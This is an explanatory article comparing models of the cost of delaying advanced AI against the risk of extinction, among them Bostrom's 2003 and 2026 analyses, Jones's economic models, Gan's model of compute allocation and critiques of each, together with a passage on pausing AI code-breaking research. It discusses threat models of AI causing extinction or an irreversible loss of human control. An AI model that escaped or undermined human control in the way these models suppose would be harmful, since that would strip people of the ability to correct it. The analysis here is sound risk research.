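The models did what the researchers asked, so nobody in the dispute blamed a malfunction. The weaknesses existed before the models, so they don't fit naturally in a list of AI risks. The NSA also warned about delay, but it meant delay in replacing encryption, so it could ask the people who run computer systems to move faster and AI researchers to slow down without contradicting itself.

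### Would a pause have protected anyone?

A pause would only need to delay adversaries until most systems had changed to the new encryption, though Goldwasser is right that it can't prevent them from making the same discoveries. In an invented example, adversaries working alone would learn to break the old encryption in 4 years. Without a warning, organisations would take 6 years to replace it and would be exposed for 2. If research by American companies prompted a warning, organisations would finish in 3 years. They would then be exposed only if an adversary stole the findings at the start, in which case the exposure would last all 3 years. If *p* is the probability of theft, the expected exposure is 3*p* years with the research and 2 years without it, so the research makes people safer if *p* is below about 67%.

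The research already done seems to have sped up the response. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for changing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected.

But the reported request concerned further research, after the companies had given their warning. The best argument for a pause is that more findings about the old encryption would probably add little to the urgency of replacing it and would give a thief more to steal. That argument is weaker for information that must stay secret for decades. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A pause would make them wait longer to read those messages, but only new encryption can protect the messages people send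 next year.

Research on the new encryption is different because weaknesses are much easier to correct before everyone has adopted it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at testing encryption, since the standards are changing anyway. In November, Anthropic published work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser judged that the proposed attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Nobody would have had this reassurance if the researchers had stopped.

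A narrow pause could therefore cover attacks on the old encryption and leave researchers free to test its replacement. It is unclear whether the NSA asked for anything so limited. According to VandeHei, the agency examines and occasionally slows unreleased models more than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or withdrawn several. Civilian agencies normally have to publish their reasons when they waive a safeguard for AI, but the administration hasn't published its reasons for holding back these models. Hospitals and software maintainers therefore can't tell whether one of them would have helped protect their systems.

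## Calculating the cost of delaying advanced AI

While a pause in code-breaking research would hold up one field, delaying advanced AI in general would postpone all of its benefits, which some researchers expect to include cures for most diseases. Many of the same researchers think such a system might kill everyone. Several philosophers and economists have therefore tried to weigh the benefits lost through delay against the risk of catastrophe in one calculation. Their conclusions range from launching at once despite a 95% risk of extinction to rejecting a risk of 2%, mainly because they make different assumptions about what AI would provide and whose lives count.

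### The break-even point for a year's delay

About 62 million people died in 2024, according to the United Nations figures in Statistics Times (2025), and the world's population is about 8.2 billion (Our World in Data, 2023). This calculation assumes that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day of its launch, but that launching it might cause human extinction. A one-year delay would then lead to 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented, but it would also reduce the chance that all 8.2 billion people die. The expected numbers of lives lost and saved are equal if the delay cuts the chance of extinction by 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

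Waiting a year for safety work is worthwhile if the work would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, saving 82 million lives on average, but not if it would only reduce the risk to 9.5%, saving 41 million.

The calculation assumes that AI would stop all deaths immediately, that extinction would kill everyone now alive, and that every death is equally bad whatever the victim's age. It gives no weight to people who haven't been born, and it ignores other threats to humanity during the delay. It also assumes that somebody uses the year to make AI safer, since waiting doesn't reduce the risk by itself. Changing these assumptions can move the threshold a long way:

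| Assumption | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from extinction | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths | 62 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.76 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.076 |
| AI adds 10 years to an average remaining life of 40 | 620 million years of life | 410 billion years of life | 0.15 |
| AI prevents all deaths, and 100 billion future people count too | 62 million lives | 108.2 billion lives | 0.057 |
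| Every year of a billion-year future counts equally | 1 year | 1 billion years | 0.0000001 |

The threshold also falls if the initial risk is high, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. With a 50% risk of extinction, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.38 percentage points.

A slow rollout would have little effect on the total number of additional deaths from a delay. If new treatments took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would move the whole rollout back by a year. The additional deaths would still add up to about one year's worth, but they would occur later. As with driverless cars, the loss also depends on the baseline, which here includes any progress ordinary medicine would make in the meantime.

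### Bostrom in 2003: delay is costly, but safety comes first

The last row of the table follows an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives a second.

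Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety first, even though these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay that people could realistically cause, which would last years or decades, would lose only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from failing to expand at all, although the original paper was about delay.

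This argument assumes that humanity is otherwise safe while it waits. Suppose instead that wars, pandemics and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and that safe AI would remove them. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to cut the risk of extinction from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, no matter how many future people are counted. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares these two kinds of risk and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

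Bostrom's conclusion was less clear for people who hold a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist, not because it prevents others from being born. If nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If advanced technology might give some people alive today extremely long lives, those who hold this view would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the technology arrives.

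### Bostrom in 2026: how long should living people wait?

Bostrom (2026) returned to this second group 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Many other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette.

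In the simplest version of the model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when 1,400(1 − *x*) is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable.

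That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

A more realistic version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after it. The best time to wait is

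(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no time at all if the result is negative. Bostrom then adds three refinements, one after another. People may care less about benefits in the distant future, life may become better as well as longer, and each additional year may be worth less to someone who already expects a long life. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best waiting times are:

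| Version of the model | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future benefits count 3% less each year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years |
| Additional years are also worth gradually less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Very fast and very slow progress in reducing the risk both favour a short wait. If the risk halves every year, there is soon little left to remove, and if it hardly falls, people die during the wait for almost no reduction in risk. With no progress at all, an immediate launch is the best choice in the life-expectancy version even at a risk of 95%, though not at 99%.

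The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average remaining life of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets the rate at 2.5% a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young and would die decades from now. With the actual rate of 0.76%, the best wait for an initial risk of 20% rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the best wait would still be measured in years. For an initial risk of 5%, launching immediately remains the best choice.

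Bostrom also considers when a pause would be most useful. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), safety researchers have to study its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research. Bostrom assumes that they would then reduce the risk by 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for another year, with slower progress after that. On these assumptions, it is often best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before releasing it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on safety research speeding up once AGI exists, for which the paper gives plausible reasons but no measurements.

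The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. A treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would favour a later one. If people expected such a treatment within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most of them would still be alive.

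### Whose interests and wishes are missing?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose well-being was central to his earlier work, and that this omission largely produces the new result. The table of thresholds supports this criticism, since the required cut in risk falls from 0.76 points to almost nothing once a very long future counts.

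Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In replies to readers under an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. Haggstrom calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause" and argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postpone the one that counts future generations.

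Another objection is that living people care about more than their own life expectancy. Many want their grandchildren to be happy and humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. That doesn't cover concern for people who aren't born yet. One reader argued that this concern is weak in practice, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Another cited nuclear waste policies that plan for hundreds of years as evidence that people do care. Both can be right, since people may care about future generations but not enough to give up much for them.

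Haggstrom's strongest point is that people who don't want to risk extinction can't opt out of a launch that affects the whole planet, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population instead. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. But dying patients haven't consented to a delay either, so by the same reasoning a vote would have to cover delay too.

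In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is also equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. A launch that killed 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would therefore count as an improvement, because average life expectancy would be 42 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a calculation of average life expectancy needs a further rule about how a policy distributes deaths.

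### Jones: is AI worth the risk for income or for longer lives?

The economist Charles Jones starts with income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by a rate *g* each year but has a chance δ of ending humanity in each year of use. People should go on using it until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, which makes *v* roughly 6.

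Suppose AI produces 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and each percentage point of risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Another year of use is then worthwhile, because the 10% gain exceeds the 6% loss. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and people should stop using AI immediately. The size of the population and the length of the future don't affect the result, because the people whom growth would make richer are the same people whom extinction would deprive of their lives.

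As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and additional income becomes worth less. Jones measures how quickly income loses its value by a number called γ. Each time consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls by half if γ is 1, by three-quarters if γ is 2, and by seven-eighths if γ is 3. With a yearly risk of 1%, the best policy changes as follows:

| γ | How long to use the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
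|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

In the first row, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the other two rows, they are soon comfortable enough to stop taking the risk. Poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, because additional income is worth more to them. A world government using this model would therefore face a conflict between rich and poor countries over when to stop.

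Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. It also allows AI to cut the death rate in half, from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. The following are the highest risks of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| What AI provides | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
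| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a person's life. Longer lives justify much more risk, because AI would then end lives in one outcome and extend them in the other, and the diminishing value of extra income doesn't apply. Jones therefore gives much weaker support to an official who would accept a serious risk of extinction to avoid economic stagnation than to one who would accept it because they expect AI to cure heart disease.

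Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no medical benefit, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% for a γ of 2, because extinction counts as a greater loss. If AI lowers the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer. Counting future people therefore doesn't always favour caution. Bostrom reached a different conclusion in 2003 because he assumed that a delay only postpones the benefits, while Jones compares having them with never having them.

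Jones's second model also leaves out the possibility that safety research lowers the risk over time. This is its main limitation for judging a temporary delay, and Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait for such research. Houlden (2024) added safety progress and pauses to the analysis in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*. An August 2025 update corrected a programming error and showed that the original calculation had missed some worthwhile pauses.

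In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also examines spending money to reduce the risk without delaying AI. Jones estimates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of death. In most scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. A government that hasn't tried this would find it hard to argue that delay is the only way to make AI safer.

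### How much safety does a month buy?

All these calculations depend on how much a delay would reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) expresses this as the value of a month, which is how much the total hazard of catastrophe falls when AI arrives one month later. The simple break-even point of 0.76 percentage points a year is about 0.06 percentage points a month. The paper also shows that slowing research delays AI by less than one might expect. Halving researchers' share of computing power, for example, doesn't double the time they need, because the total available keeps growing.

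*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and building stronger models. Each month that a powerful model is in use adds some risk of an irreversible loss of human control, and so does each step to a stronger model. A slower schedule spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the total risk from use and leaves the risk from the steps unchanged unless safety research improves in the meantime.

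In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 75% if the company develops AI at full speed. The company could instead start with only safety research, then follow its original development path with a delay of no more than 12 months. Because its total computing power would have grown by then, the company would need a smaller share of it to follow that path and could use the rest for safety. The risk would fall to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

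A fall of 67 percentage points for a year's delay is almost 90 times the simple threshold. If the scenario is even roughly right, someone who cares only about people now alive should still want the delay. But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data, and people could survive a loss of control. The plan also takes computing power away from customers, so the improvement isn't due to the delay alone.

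The result depends most on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, a regulator in the same scenario would have to either loosen its strict limit on risk or extend the 12-month deadline. Evidence that safety research works would therefore help settle the argument more than another estimate of how many people die each year.

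### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

A society that delays AI can still launch it next year, but it cannot reverse extinction. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), who show that adopting a transformative technology more slowly can be best when some of its harms are hard to reverse.

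In a hypothetical example, an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of killing everyone. If a company launches it now, 1.64 billion people die on average. Suppose the company could instead wait a year for a test that always reveals whether the system is dangerous, and would need another ten years to repair it if it is. If 62 million people die in each year of waiting, the average death toll falls to about 186 million. Even a poor test would be worth the wait if it had more than about a 3% chance of exposing a dangerous system and never gave false alarms. If the test reveals nothing, or if the company would launch regardless of the result, 62 million people die during the year of waiting and the launch is no safer.

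Bostrom's 2026 paper includes less reliable tests of this kind. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because a system that keeps passing doesn't have to wait as long as the worst case would require. The risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are still better off on average. Option value therefore supports delay only while people are learning something that could change the decision.

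Defenders of speed can reply that delay also causes irreversible losses. Someone who dies of cancer a month before the cure arrives has no further choices, and the same is true of the 62 million people who die each year. This is correct about individuals, and the break-even calculation already counts their deaths. But extinction also removes everyone who could learn from the mistake. People who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one have another reason to treat the two losses differently.

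Waiting can also limit society's later choices. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have been more useful. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, the eventual launch could be more abrupt and dangerous. A cautious country could also lose its lead to a less careful rival, and so lose the chance to pause when the most dangerous systems arrive.

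### Can endless delay be an existential catastrophe?

In 2003 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part includes permanent stagnation. If humanity could achieve a vastly better future only with advanced AI, giving it up for ever would count as an existential risk under this definition, even if everyone lived comfortably.

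A delay of a year or even a century wouldn't meet the definition, because it isn't permanent. Inaction therefore counts among the worst risks only if nobody can later reverse it. A temporary delay would still have an opportunity cost, but on Bostrom's 2003 view that cost is tiny compared with the loss from extinction. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban on superintelligence, seem to favour building it eventually.

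A temporary ban could still become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Each generation of leaders might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, even if it expected the next to go ahead. Competition would probably prevent this if many companies or countries could build advanced AI. The danger would be greater under a single world authority that could enforce a ban everywhere.

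Suppose such a ban cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points but had a 6% chance of never ending. If permanent stagnation were as bad as extinction, the ban would do more harm than good. If stagnation were half as bad, its expected harm would equal 3 points of extinction risk, and the ban would be worthwhile. Most people would probably consider stagnation much less bad than extinction, since billions of people could still lead good lives. In Bostrom's 2026 model, however, stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction even for people now alive, because they would lose 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life.

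A ban would also be hard to make permanent. A later government can repeal it, and enforcing it for thousands of years would require extraordinary control, whereas extinction is permanent without any enforcement. The design of a pause affects how likely it is to last too long. If a leading company stops for extra tests, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom considers an international prohibition the most likely to become permanent. A fixed end date or regular votes on renewal would reduce that danger, although a fixed date could force a launch before the system was safe.
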